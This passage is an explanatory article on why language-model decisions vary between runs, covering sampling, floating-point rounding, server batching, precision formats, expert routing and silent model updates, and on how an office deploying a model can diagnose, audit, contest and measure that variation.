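# Sampling Nondeterminism and the Reproducibility of AI Decisions

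## How a model reaches a decision, and what it means to repeat one

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Banks, hospitals, courts and public offices use these programs to sort cases, draft findings and sometimes make decisions. Given the same case twice, a model can return two different decisions. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software chooses each piece partly at random, which is called sampling. The rest comes from the systems that run the model, including arithmetic whose last digits change with the hardware and how busy it is. Reproducibility concerns how far, and in what sense, a second attempt gives the same result as the first. It matters most where someone may later have to check the decision, challenge it or make it again.

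The example throughout is an imaginary public office that has a model read benefit applications and answer each with a single word, GRANT or REFUSE. A run is one complete execution of the system on one application.

### From scores to a decision

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed and typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. At each step the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

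Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. A setting called temperature, written T, enters by dividing every logit first. Suppose GRANT and REFUSE are single tokens, the model gives them logits of 2.0 and 1.0, and every other token scores too low to matter. Then

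P(GRANT) = e^(2.0/T) / (e^(2.0/T) + e^(1.0/T))

| Temperature | P(GRANT) | P(REFUSE) | Refusals to expect in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 269 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 119 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 7 |
| Greedy decoding | certain | none | 0 |

The applicant's file and the model's scoring of it are the same in every row. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. A low temperature is therefore much less effective at making decisions repeatable when the logits are close. If they were 2.0 and 1.9, the office would still refuse about 38 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.2.

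Greedy decoding means always taking the token with the highest logit. People also call it temperature zero, although the formula would divide by zero at that value. Software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually skips the random draw and takes the top token.

The draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers between 0 and 1. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In the benefit case at temperature 1, a number below 0.7311 gives GRANT and anything else gives REFUSE. Hydari and Iqbal use this to prove that sampled text can be perfectly repeatable. If two copies of a model have the same input, seed and computed scores, they divide the range from 0 to 1 at the same points and draw the same number, so they enter the next step with identical text. The proof doesn't apply if the scores differ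 at all. If the draw is 0.7308 and a tiny change in the arithmetic moves the boundary down to 0.7305, the office refuses a claim it would otherwise have granted.

Most real systems also write some reasoning before they decide, so small differences can grow. The reasoning might describe the applicant's earnings as "irregular" in one run and "modest" in another. Every later logit depends on the text so far, so the final scores may no longer be 2.0 and 1.0. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support system in which a few different tokens turn an order lookup into an escalation to staff.

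The office probably shares its model with other users. An inference server processes requests from many users together in a batch, which makes better use of the hardware but can slightly alter the computed logits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how such a server can be deterministic and still give a user varying answers. The server returns the same answers whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests, so its operator can truthfully call it deterministic. But the benefit application is only one request in the set, and the office neither sees nor controls the others, so it can get different answers to the same application.

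Greedy decoding does not prevent small numerical differences from changing a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports different results from repeated greedy runs. The risk to an applicant depends on the gap between the leading logits. A change in the third decimal place can reverse the order of 2.000 and 1.999, but not of 2.0 and 1.0. Sampled decisions are vulnerable over a much wider range. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several types of processor and found negligible variation near 0 and 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature 1, the probabilities in the benefit case fall within that range.

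### Three kinds of repeatability

The strictest standard is bitwise determinism, which requires identical inputs to give outputs that are identical down to the last bit. If the office's system meets it, running the same application twice produces exactly the same letter. This is the right standard for finding a software fault, because any difference between runs is a clue. It is also easily broken, because "identical inputs" has to cover the software versions, the hardware and, on most servers, the other requests in the batch.

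Decision-level reproducibility requires only that repeated runs reach the same decision, even if the wording changes. A model can come much closer to meeting this standard than to producing identical text. In *From Accuracy to Auditability*, a survey of AI in finance, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three small models extract names and other details from 100 synthetic reports of suspicious transactions. Under greedy decoding, spreading the computation over four processors instead of one changed the text of 15 to 18 percent of the outputs, but the extracted details still overlapped by 96 to 99 percent.

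Whether a second run repeats a decision depends on what counts as the decision. Suppose two runs on the same application both produce letters refusing a benefit, one because of income and the other because of residence. Judged by outcome alone, the second run reproduced the first. Zhou and colleagues take a stricter view for lending, and their example of a consistent result has the same reasons for denial. The reasons matter to an applicant who wants to appeal, because the two letters call for different replies.

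Replay means re-executing a past decision from its stored record, and it can succeed where both other standards fail. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a system that takes one greedy answer from a model, gets one or two more using another prompt or model, and passes them all to a fixed rule. The system acts only if the rule returns "agree". The commercial service behind it did not generate the same answers when queried again, but anyone with the stored answers can still replay the decision by applying the rule to them. This verifies only the step from answers to decision. To verify the answers themselves, an examiner would have to run the model again and get the same tokens, a standard that *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) calls bitwise replay.

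So a system can be replayable without being deterministic. But an examiner can't replay even a deterministic system's decision if its operator kept no copy of the application.

### What a repeated decision does not establish

A system that refuses everyone is perfectly repeatable, but it may not be accurate. Verma's measurements show that repeatability and accuracy are only loosely connected. Verma ran three models on the same school mathematics problems with prefix caching, a speed optimisation, switched on and then off. The wording of 34 to 47 percent of the answers changed. Average accuracy hardly moved, yet 1 to 2 percent of the problems went from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a similar or larger share went the other way. A benefit office that looked only at its overall error rate would miss both changes. Chejarla's system also shows that a replayable decision can be wrong. It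 handled 70 percent of questions without a person and still acted on 16 percent of the errors.

The office also can't tell from repeatability how the system will respond when an applicant puts the same facts in different words. The reworded application is a new input, and a deterministic system may give it a different answer from the original, even though it gives each version the same answer every time. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, found that models which looked perfectly reliable on the standard wording of a task failed substantially more often on paraphrased and reordered versions.

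They also argue that bitwise determinism should not be the default aim, because a single fixed answer hides how the model distributes its probability. The benefit case shows how this can happen. Greedy decoding returns GRANT for logits of 2.0 and 1.0 and also for 2.0 and 1.99, so the output doesn't show whether the decision was secure or nearly tied. That is a reason to measure the variation, by inspecting the logits or by sampling in a separate test, but it doesn't require an office to choose the real decision at random.

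A third confusion arises over time because, as Joshi and colleagues note, providers may replace a model without changing its name. If the office refuses a claim in January and the same file yields GRANT in March, the cause may be chance or a different model, and the two answers alone are not enough to tell which. For this reason, the test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. This helps only if the provider changes the reported name when it changes the model.

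### Auditing, contesting and investigating

Three people may come to the office wanting a decision repeated, and they want different things.

An auditor asks how often the system refuses, how often it errs, and whether it treats groups differently over many cases. This requires the rates to repeat, but not the individual outcomes. Verma calls this requirement statistical reproducibility, meaning that overall figures agree within a stated margin. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have the logits of the benefit case, and their cases are decided at temperature 1. An audit will find about 269 refusals. A second round of decisions will produce about the same number, give or take a couple of dozen, so the auditor may reasonably report that the system is stable. However, about 393 of the 1,000 people will have received different answers in the two rounds.

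Decisions can also change without any sampling. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, had a small language model decide 204,204 records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission by comparing the logits of two words, much as in the benefit case. Switching to a faster, coarser form of arithmetic changed 41 decisions on one type of processor and 39 on another. Of the records whose decisions changed on either processor, only 38 percent changed on both. The switch did not change the result of any fairness test they had fixed in advance, but one gap that was almost exactly at the limit crossed it when they weighted the records to match the population.

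Larger changes of configuration can also change an audit's results. When Zhang and Chu served a bigger model in a compressed 8-bit format, it selected 54 percent of people in the employment task, up from 45 percent, and passed a test for differences between men and women that it had failed before. They do not conclude that the compressed version is fairer. An auditor should treat the findings as applying only to the configuration tested, which the office must keep using.

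The affected person asks why their one case went as it did. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König define contesting a decision as presuming that it may be wrong and looking for evidence to overturn it. They contrast this with recourse, which accepts the decision and tells people what to change about themselves. They argue that common techniques for explaining a model do little to help someone contest a decision, because the techniques reveal at most that the model errs somewhere near that person's case. They name three kinds of evidence that can help more: that the decision-maker used wrong facts, that it ignored a fact that would have outweighed the rest, and that equally good models disagree about the person.

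Freiesleben and colleagues propose that people should be able to query the model with corrected information when a decision rests on wrong facts. Suppose a refused applicant corrects her income, the office runs the file again, and the answer is GRANT. At temperature 1, this is only weak evidence that the correction mattered, because the benefit case comes out as GRANT 73 percent of the time even if the correction has no effect on the logits. Average reproducibility across other people's files doesn't settle the question for hers. She needs either decision-level reproducibility on her own file or enough runs before and after the correction to compare the shares of GRANT.

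Their argument about disagreeing models also implies a minimum error rate. Suppose 30 percent of equally good models would grant a claim and 70 percent would refuse it. Whichever answer is right, a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one model. If the benefit case has a single correct answer, an office that samples at temperature 1 gets it wrong at least 27 percent of the time, and an applicant can point this out without knowing which answer is correct. She can't make this argument if the runs all agree, even though they may all be wrong.

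An investigator wants to know what happened in one particular run, usually because it did harm. Running the system again only shows what it does now. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on a tool for recording AI systems, calls a rerun a new experiment because the provider's model may have changed since the original run. Even if the model is the same, getting GRANT on a rerun would not explain why the system returned REFUSE in January.

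The investigator needs to replay the decision, which requires a record of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls for logs of the instructions, the outside information, the written reasoning and the outputs, together with documentation of the system and any tools it used. The outside information is easy to overlook. If the office's model looked up the applicant's earnings in a live register, and a clerk has since corrected the entry, even a fully deterministic model with the right seed will now receive different input. The investigator can replay the January decision only with a stored copy of the old entry.

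## Find where the variation comes from

Suppose the benefit office runs one stored application twenty times and gets GRANT seventeen times and REFUSE three times. Random sampling could cause this split, but so could a busy server, a mix of different processors, or an edit to the earnings register between runs. These causes need different fixes, so it makes sense to rule them out one at a time, starting with the easiest to test.

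### Deliberate sampling

Sampling is the first source to check because an operator can switch it off with one setting. In the benefit case, greedy decoding removes all the refusals. If the twenty runs still disagree under greedy decoding, something other than the random draw is making them differ.

The operator has to change the setting everywhere, though, because one decision may involve several calls to a model, each with its own temperature. The system in *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), which screens cryptocurrency transfers for money laundering, ran two of its components at a temperature of 0.2 and a third at 0.1. Setting only one of them to zero would leave the others sampling at random. The system also computed a seed for each call from the case, the component and the sample number, and reused that seed for retries. A system that picks a new seed for each retry can vary even though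 its operator believes the seed is fixed.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers hold most of the numbers in a language model in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Thinking Machines Lab explains the consequence with three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but only 1,250 fits, so the rest disappears. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the answer:

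(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros). It doesn't have enough digits to hold the 0.1, so the sum is still 1e20, and subtracting 1e20 gives 0. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative, which means that grouping the terms differently can change the result. In another demonstration, the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. The correct total was zero, and all the errors were tiny.

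A model computes each logit through very long sums, often at low precision. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, stores only 7 bits after the leading digit, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Suppose the office's model computes 20.05 for GRANT and 20.02 for REFUSE. Both round to 20.0, and the software's tie-breaking rule decides the claim. If adding the terms in a different order gives 20.07 for REFUSE, that score rounds to 20.125, and the office refuses the claim.

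Rounding alone doesn't make a system vary, because the same additions in the same order produce the same errors. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices (grids of numbers) 1,000 times on a graphics processor, or GPU, and got identical bits every time. *Mojo* (2026), a paper on a programming language for financial AI, reports that a fixed calculation also repeated exactly on an Apple GPU. But splitting one matrix multiplication into partial sums in six different ways gave six different results. An investigator therefore has to find what changed the order.

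### How a busy server changes an answer

On a shared server, the variation usually comes from the load. The benefit application may be the only request at night but share a batch with 31 others at eleven in the morning. The batch size sets the shape of the matrix multiplications, and that shape determines how the GPU's kernels divide up the work. Kernels are the small programs that carry out each operation.

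Suppose each result requires a sum of 4,096 products. With 32 requests, there may be enough separate sums to keep every GPU core busy, so each core can compute a whole sum. With one request, many cores would be idle, so the kernel may split the sum into four parts of 1,024 products, compute them on four cores and add the subtotals. The two methods are algebraically equivalent but round at different points, so the last digits of the logits differ. This usually doesn't change the decision, but if GRANT and REFUSE are nearly tied, it can reverse their order and therefore the decision on the claim.

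*LLM-42* (2026) reports that such sums occur in matrix multiplication, attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones), normalisation and communication between processors. Generating a single token involves a great many of them.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on a full-size model in September 2025. It gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. This produced 80 distinct outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched. Only the kernels had changed, so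 this is strong evidence for the diagnosis. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another program for serving models, accepted the diagnosis and built on the lab's kernels.

A GPU's cores can work at the same time and still produce the same bits on every run, as the 1,000 identical multiplications showed. Engineers have found ways to split a sum across cores and combine the subtotals in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. Some GPU operations, called atomic adds, do add numbers in order of arrival, so their results can change from run to run, but the calculation that turns text into logits typically contains none. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the popular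 explanation that results vary because concurrent threads finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage in order to dispute it.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) independently supports this. Each test sequence was run twice alone and then in a batch, and the two lone runs produced the same tokens in every valid experiment. If thread timing were responsible, those runs should have differed too. Thread timing may still matter in particular software. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way of splitting matrix multiplications in which thread scheduling does affect the order of operations, so an investigator should repeat the lone run on the actual system before attributing the variation to load.

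Load rarely changes any given token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small model in float16, a 16-bit format more precise than bfloat16, and compared its top choice at 32,640 steps, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top choice changed at 62 steps (0.19 percent). At all 62, the two highest logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3 percent of all steps.

Studies disagree on whether smaller batches reduce variation. Yuan and colleagues found slightly more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, while *Beyond Reproducibility* found more with larger ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64, and exactly the same statistics at 16, 32 and 64. They conclude that the software used a single summation rule for those three sizes. If they are right, variation depends on whether a change in load makes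 the software switch rules, and the switching points differ between systems.

They also found that a test can miss the problem, depending on the input length and batch sizes it uses. With inputs of 512 tokens, batch size made no difference to the numbers. With 384 tokens, a batch size of 32 made no difference, but batch sizes of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the leading logits at about 54 percent of steps. An office that tested only 512-token applications could wrongly conclude that load didn't affect its server.

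Earlier requests can also affect the output, as simultaneous ones can. Prefix caching speeds up processing by saving intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as the office's standing instructions. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which the software processes tokens in blocks of 32, so a 128-token input needs four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the software treats old and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48. It then adds five subtotals instead of four, which changes the rounding. This is a plausible explanation for the changes in wording that Verma measured with the cache on and off, although Verma did not trace them inside the software.

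### The number and type of processors

A large model may not fit on one GPU, so operators divide it among several. Each GPU computes part of a sum, and the system combines the parts. Going from two GPUs to four regroups the additions, much as changing the batch size does. A different type of GPU may run different kernels.

Yuan and colleagues varied these factors together. They gave five sets of mathematics and programming problems to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). Two of the models write long reasoning before they answer. Each model ran under twelve configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). All runs used greedy decoding. The table shows the spread of bfloat16 results across the twelve configurations on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

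| Model | Long reasoning | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92 points | 119 tokens |

People often quote the first row as a variation of "up to 9 percent" and 9,000 tokens. Both figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configurations is larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. Its answer length still had a standard deviation of 2,774 tokens, and at least two configurations produced different text for 99.6 percent of the problems.

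Their attempts to separate the factors gave less clear results. Four L40S processors generally produced more variation than two, but with A100s the pattern was inconsistent and often reversed. Results varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. An operator could not use these findings to predict which configuration will change a given case.

Different hardware can also change final decisions. *Who Makes the Decision?* compared the same small model on an Apple laptop chip and an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The flags matched on 97.5 percent of 479 paired calls and differed on about 12. The calls used a temperature of 0.5, so the figure reflects sampling in borderline cases as well as differences in arithmetic. In Zhou and colleagues' test on reports of suspicious transactions, described earlier, spreading a model over more processors changed the wording far more than the extracted facts.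 *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the results of batch-invariant kernels still depend on the type of GPU, so removing the batch effect does not make results match across GPU types.

The investigator should treat the software on the processor as a separate factor. Verma kept the model, prompts and greedy decoding fixed and changed only the library that performs the attention step, from FlashAttention to FlashInfer. The text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts across three model families. Verma reran only one model with the same library, and its text changed on under 1 percent of prompts. So a routine software upgrade could change the office's letters even if the model and hardware stay the same.

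### Numerical precision

Precision determines how large these disturbances are. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran one small model in three precision formats on the same type of GPU and compared inputs run alone with inputs run in batches of 32.

| Format | Bits after the leading digit | Smallest non-zero change in the logit gap | Changed tokens in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
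| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |

Float16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, so its steps should be 2³ = 8 times finer, and the measured ratio was exactly 8. Float32 has 13 more bits than float16, so the ratio should be 2¹³ = 8,192, and the measurement matched. This is good evidence that rounding produces the disturbance. An investigator can also test for rounding by repeating the computation in float32. If the difference disappears, rounding probably caused it.

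Float32 doesn't remove all the variation, however. Yuan and colleagues call it near-perfect, and their models' accuracy on AIME'24 hardly varied in that format. But on their hardest programming problems, 24 percent of one reasoning model's answers and 30 percent of the other's still diverged somewhere across the twelve configurations. Float32 also needs about twice the memory and time, which their LayerCast method tries to reduce.

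A change of number format alone can cause variation. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) switched models between bfloat16 and float16 on identical hardware and saw different output for 49 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the task. If the office's supplier changed formats between January and March, the applicant's file could produce different output even with the same model and an idle server.

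### Near-ties and long reasoning

*Beyond Reproducibility* explains why mid-range probabilities vary most. The paper ran test questions 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen questions, using four models on four types of processor, all in bfloat16. The logits moved by similar amounts across the probability range, but softmax flattens out near 0 and 1, so the same shift changes probabilities there less. With two possible tokens, widening the logit gap by 0.125 raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.53, but raises 0.99 only to about 0.991.

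Models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters showed similar variation at the same token probabilities. The paper infers that one model's answers are more repeatable than another's mainly because its tokens less often have middling probabilities or because its answers are shorter. It suggests that an operator could estimate how much a case's answer is likely to vary from a single run, by looking for tokens with middling probabilities. This would take much less computation than repeating every case, but it would not detect a changed model or document.

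Long reasoning makes variation more likely because each additional token is another chance for a near-tie to reverse. If every token had the 0.19 percent chance of changing that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, a 10-token answer would stay the same after a change of batch 98 percent of the time, but a 1,000-token answer only 15 percent of the time. The rate will differ for other models and texts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

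Reasoning models also often produce near-ties between candidate tokens. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, while in another "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64. The choice of word hardly matters in itself, but the reasoning that follows can diverge and reach different answers. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, the first difference between runs appeared after 46 tokens on average in bfloat16 and after 430 in float16.

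### Expert routing

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router scores them for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. Two experts can be almost level at the cut-off, long before the model scores GRANT and REFUSE, and a change in the last digit of a score can then replace one with the other. The replacement may compute something quite different, so a tiny error can cause a much larger one.

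Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing choices differ between two programs. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, then passed the same text through a second program used for training. About 10 percent of the routing choices differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When they forced the second program to reuse the first program's choices, the average difference between the two sets of probabilities fell by half, nearly to the level of a model without routing. This shows that routing amplifies small differences. But the two programs differ far more than two runs of one program do, so the study doesn't show how often two requests to the same server take different routes.

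There is less direct evidence from serving. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that near a routing tie, ordinary floating-point software can select different experts from run to run or from machine to machine. Verma sent one prompt through several models in five batch contexts and repeated this five times. Two ordinary models gave one and two distinct answers, while two mixture-of-experts models gave two and an average of 3.8. But the models differed in size and origin as well as design, and Verma did not record which experts they used. An investigator who suspects routing should log the selected experts and check whether the selection changed before the text did.

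### Silent model updates

All the causes so far can produce variation while the model stays the same. A provider may also replace or adjust the model without changing its name, and such a change is hard to tell from ordinary variation. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) points out that if a system isn't deterministic, a customer can detect a silent change only statistically.

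In the benefit case, suppose the office keeps one reference application, and an update lowers its chance of GRANT from 73 to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the office would need about 200 runs before the update and 200 after. If the system were bitwise deterministic, a single changed output would show that the model or its configuration had changed.

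### Changing tool results, and differences that compound

Some systems let the model act as an agent, which calls tools such as a search engine or a database and uses each result to choose its next step. Those results can change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as when a search engine reorders its pages or a clerk corrects a record. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that varying tool results can lead an agent to take different paths even under deterministic decoding.

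An agent can still be inconsistent when its tools always return the same results. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used such tools and found an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of tool calls in ten runs, depending on the condition. The researchers did not test temperature zero, so sampling may explain much of this variation. They warn that real tools, whose results vary, would probably make agents less consistent.

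Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested temperature zero as part of a study of 60,000 attempts by coding agents at 500 programming tasks, with ten runs of each configuration. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run of a configuration. Temperature zero delayed the first difference between runs but did not make the scores more stable. For one agent, the standard deviation of the score rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

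One of their cases shows how a small difference grows. Two greedy runs of the same agent had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

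Agents are so exposed to variation because they take many steps. If two runs have a 99 percent chance of agreeing at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that they agree at all of 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it is about 95 percent. Real steps aren't independent, because once two runs differ, they work from different text and are likely to differ again. But different paths can lead to the same result, as when two different searches find the same record. The 60 percent therefore estimates how often two runs take exactly the same path, and they may reach the same decision more often than that.

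Two runs of an agent can solve a similar number of tasks but differ in which tasks they solve. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven configurations of an agent twice each on 50 tasks at temperature zero. In six of them, the number of solved tasks changed by only 1 to 3 between runs. But in each of those six, the second run failed 2 to 7 tasks that the first had solved, and solved 2 to 5 that the first had failed.

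### A diagnostic order

Before testing anything, the investigator should compare the complete text the model received in the two original runs, including every tool result. If the texts differ, the difference arose before the model's last calculation, and the search should begin with that difference. If they match, the investigator can use that text as the test case, replay the stored tool results and work through the steps below, changing one factor at each step and restoring it before the next.

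| Step | What to change | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set every temperature to zero | If the variation stops, sampling caused it |
| 2 | Nothing: repeat the greedy run alone on one machine, with the cache off | If these runs differ, look for a kernel that adds in order of arrival or a setting that still varies |
| 3 | Add other requests, in batches of several sizes | A difference points to server load |
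| 4 | Turn on prefix caching | A difference points to earlier requests |
| 5 | Change the attention library or the software version | A difference points to an upgrade |
| 6 | Change the number of processors, then their type | A difference points to the hardware |
| 7 | Repeat any step that showed a difference, in float32 | If the difference disappears, rounding was behind it |
| 8 | Nothing: in a mixture-of-experts model, log the experts during any step that showed a difference | If the experts change before the text does, routing amplified the error |
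| 9 | Repeat the case on a later date | A new difference points to a changed model or service |
| 10 | Let the tools run live | A difference points to outside information |

Step 2 is easy to skip, but without it no later difference can be interpreted clearly. Comparing logits as well as text also helps. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's float16 comparison, batching altered the logit gap at about half of the steps but changed the token at only 45 of 32,640. The logits can therefore reveal a cause in a handful of runs, while the text may not show it for a long time. If 8 runs in 1,000 diverge, as they did when naming Feynman's birthplace, a set of twenty runs has only a 15 percent chance of containing one of them.

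A single difference shows that load can change a model's text, but not how often it does. In Verma's first sweep, a batch of eight changed one model's answer at the 58th token, but five further sweeps with the same model produced only one answer.

An office that rents its model from a provider can't carry out steps 2 to 8, because it controls neither the server nor the batch. It can still compare runs made at different times. If twenty greedy runs within one hour disagree, the likely cause is server load or the provider spreading requests over different machines. If all the runs give one answer in January and a different one in March, the model or its configuration has probably changed, and the office can ask the provider what it changed between those dates.

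## Measure how often the decision changes

Even after the benefit office learns why one application came out as GRANT seventeen times and REFUSE three times, it doesn't know how many other applicants' decisions would also change between runs. To find out, it has to take a sample of its own cases and run each one repeatedly. It should choose what to count before it starts, because the usual measures can give very different impressions of the same runs.

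### What to count

Exact match is the share of cases on which every run gives an identical result. If the office applies it to whole letters, a moved comma counts as much as a reversed decision. It is more useful when applied to decisions alone, but it falls with more runs because each one adds another chance of a mismatch.

The flip rate is the share of a case's runs whose decision differs from the most common decision for that case. For the application above, it is 3 out of 20, or 15 percent. The flip rate is easy to explain, but a small number of runs makes close cases look steadier than they are. If two decisions are equally likely, the true flip rate is 50 percent. Three runs will agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the measured flip rate will average only 25 percent.

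Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two runs on the same case reach different decisions. Let p be the chance of GRANT, and assume the runs are independent. Two runs differ if the first gives GRANT and the second REFUSE, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. So

pairwise disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

| Chance of GRANT | Flip rate | Pairwise disagreement |
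|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When a case almost always gets the same decision, pairwise disagreement is almost double the flip rate, because either run can produce the less common decision. With two possible decisions, pairwise disagreement can't rise above 0.5, so a figure of 0.42 is close to the worst possible.

To estimate the chance that two runs disagree, the office counts pairs of test runs. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. With a 17-to-3 split, 17 × 3 = 51 of those pairs contain one GRANT and one REFUSE, which gives an estimate of 27 percent. Unlike the flip rate, this estimate isn't too low on average when there are few runs, and it needs only two. But it doesn't show which decision is more likely. The chance of disagreement is the same for an applicant with a 70 percent chance of GRANT as for one with a 30 percent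 chance.

Two texts agree semantically when they mean the same thing. The office needs some measure of semantic agreement to compare its letters, and lenders use a narrower measure, the overlap between the stated reasons for refusal. Evaluators usually automate the comparison with a similarity score or another model. A similarity score can be high for "the applicant is eligible" and "the applicant is not eligible" because they share nearly all their words. A model used as a judge can misinterpret the texts, and its judgments may vary from run to run.

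These problems are a reason to compare decisions before wording. Measuring agreement on the separate findings behind a decision can also be misleading, even though there are more of them to compare. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on open research problems, had two AI judges grade each submission four times against long lists of criteria. On one list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was consistent on 94.9 percent of the individual criteria and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra on 89.7 percent. Yet Opus gave the same overall grade in all four runs to only 57.7 percent of submissions, compared with 86.5 percent for GPT-6-Astra, probably because Opus's disagreements fell more often on criteria that decided whether a submission passed. GPT-6-Astra's figures also need care, because its grades were perfectly consistent at the higher pass levels only in the sense that it passed no submissions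 there.

### Setting up the test

The cases should come from the office's real files, because invented ones may be more clear-cut. A random sample will contain few close cases, so the office should add more. It can find them by running each candidate file through the model once and looking for middling probabilities on GRANT and REFUSE, as *Beyond Reproducibility* suggests. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the office can use files on which its own officers disagreed, or refusals that were reversed on appeal.

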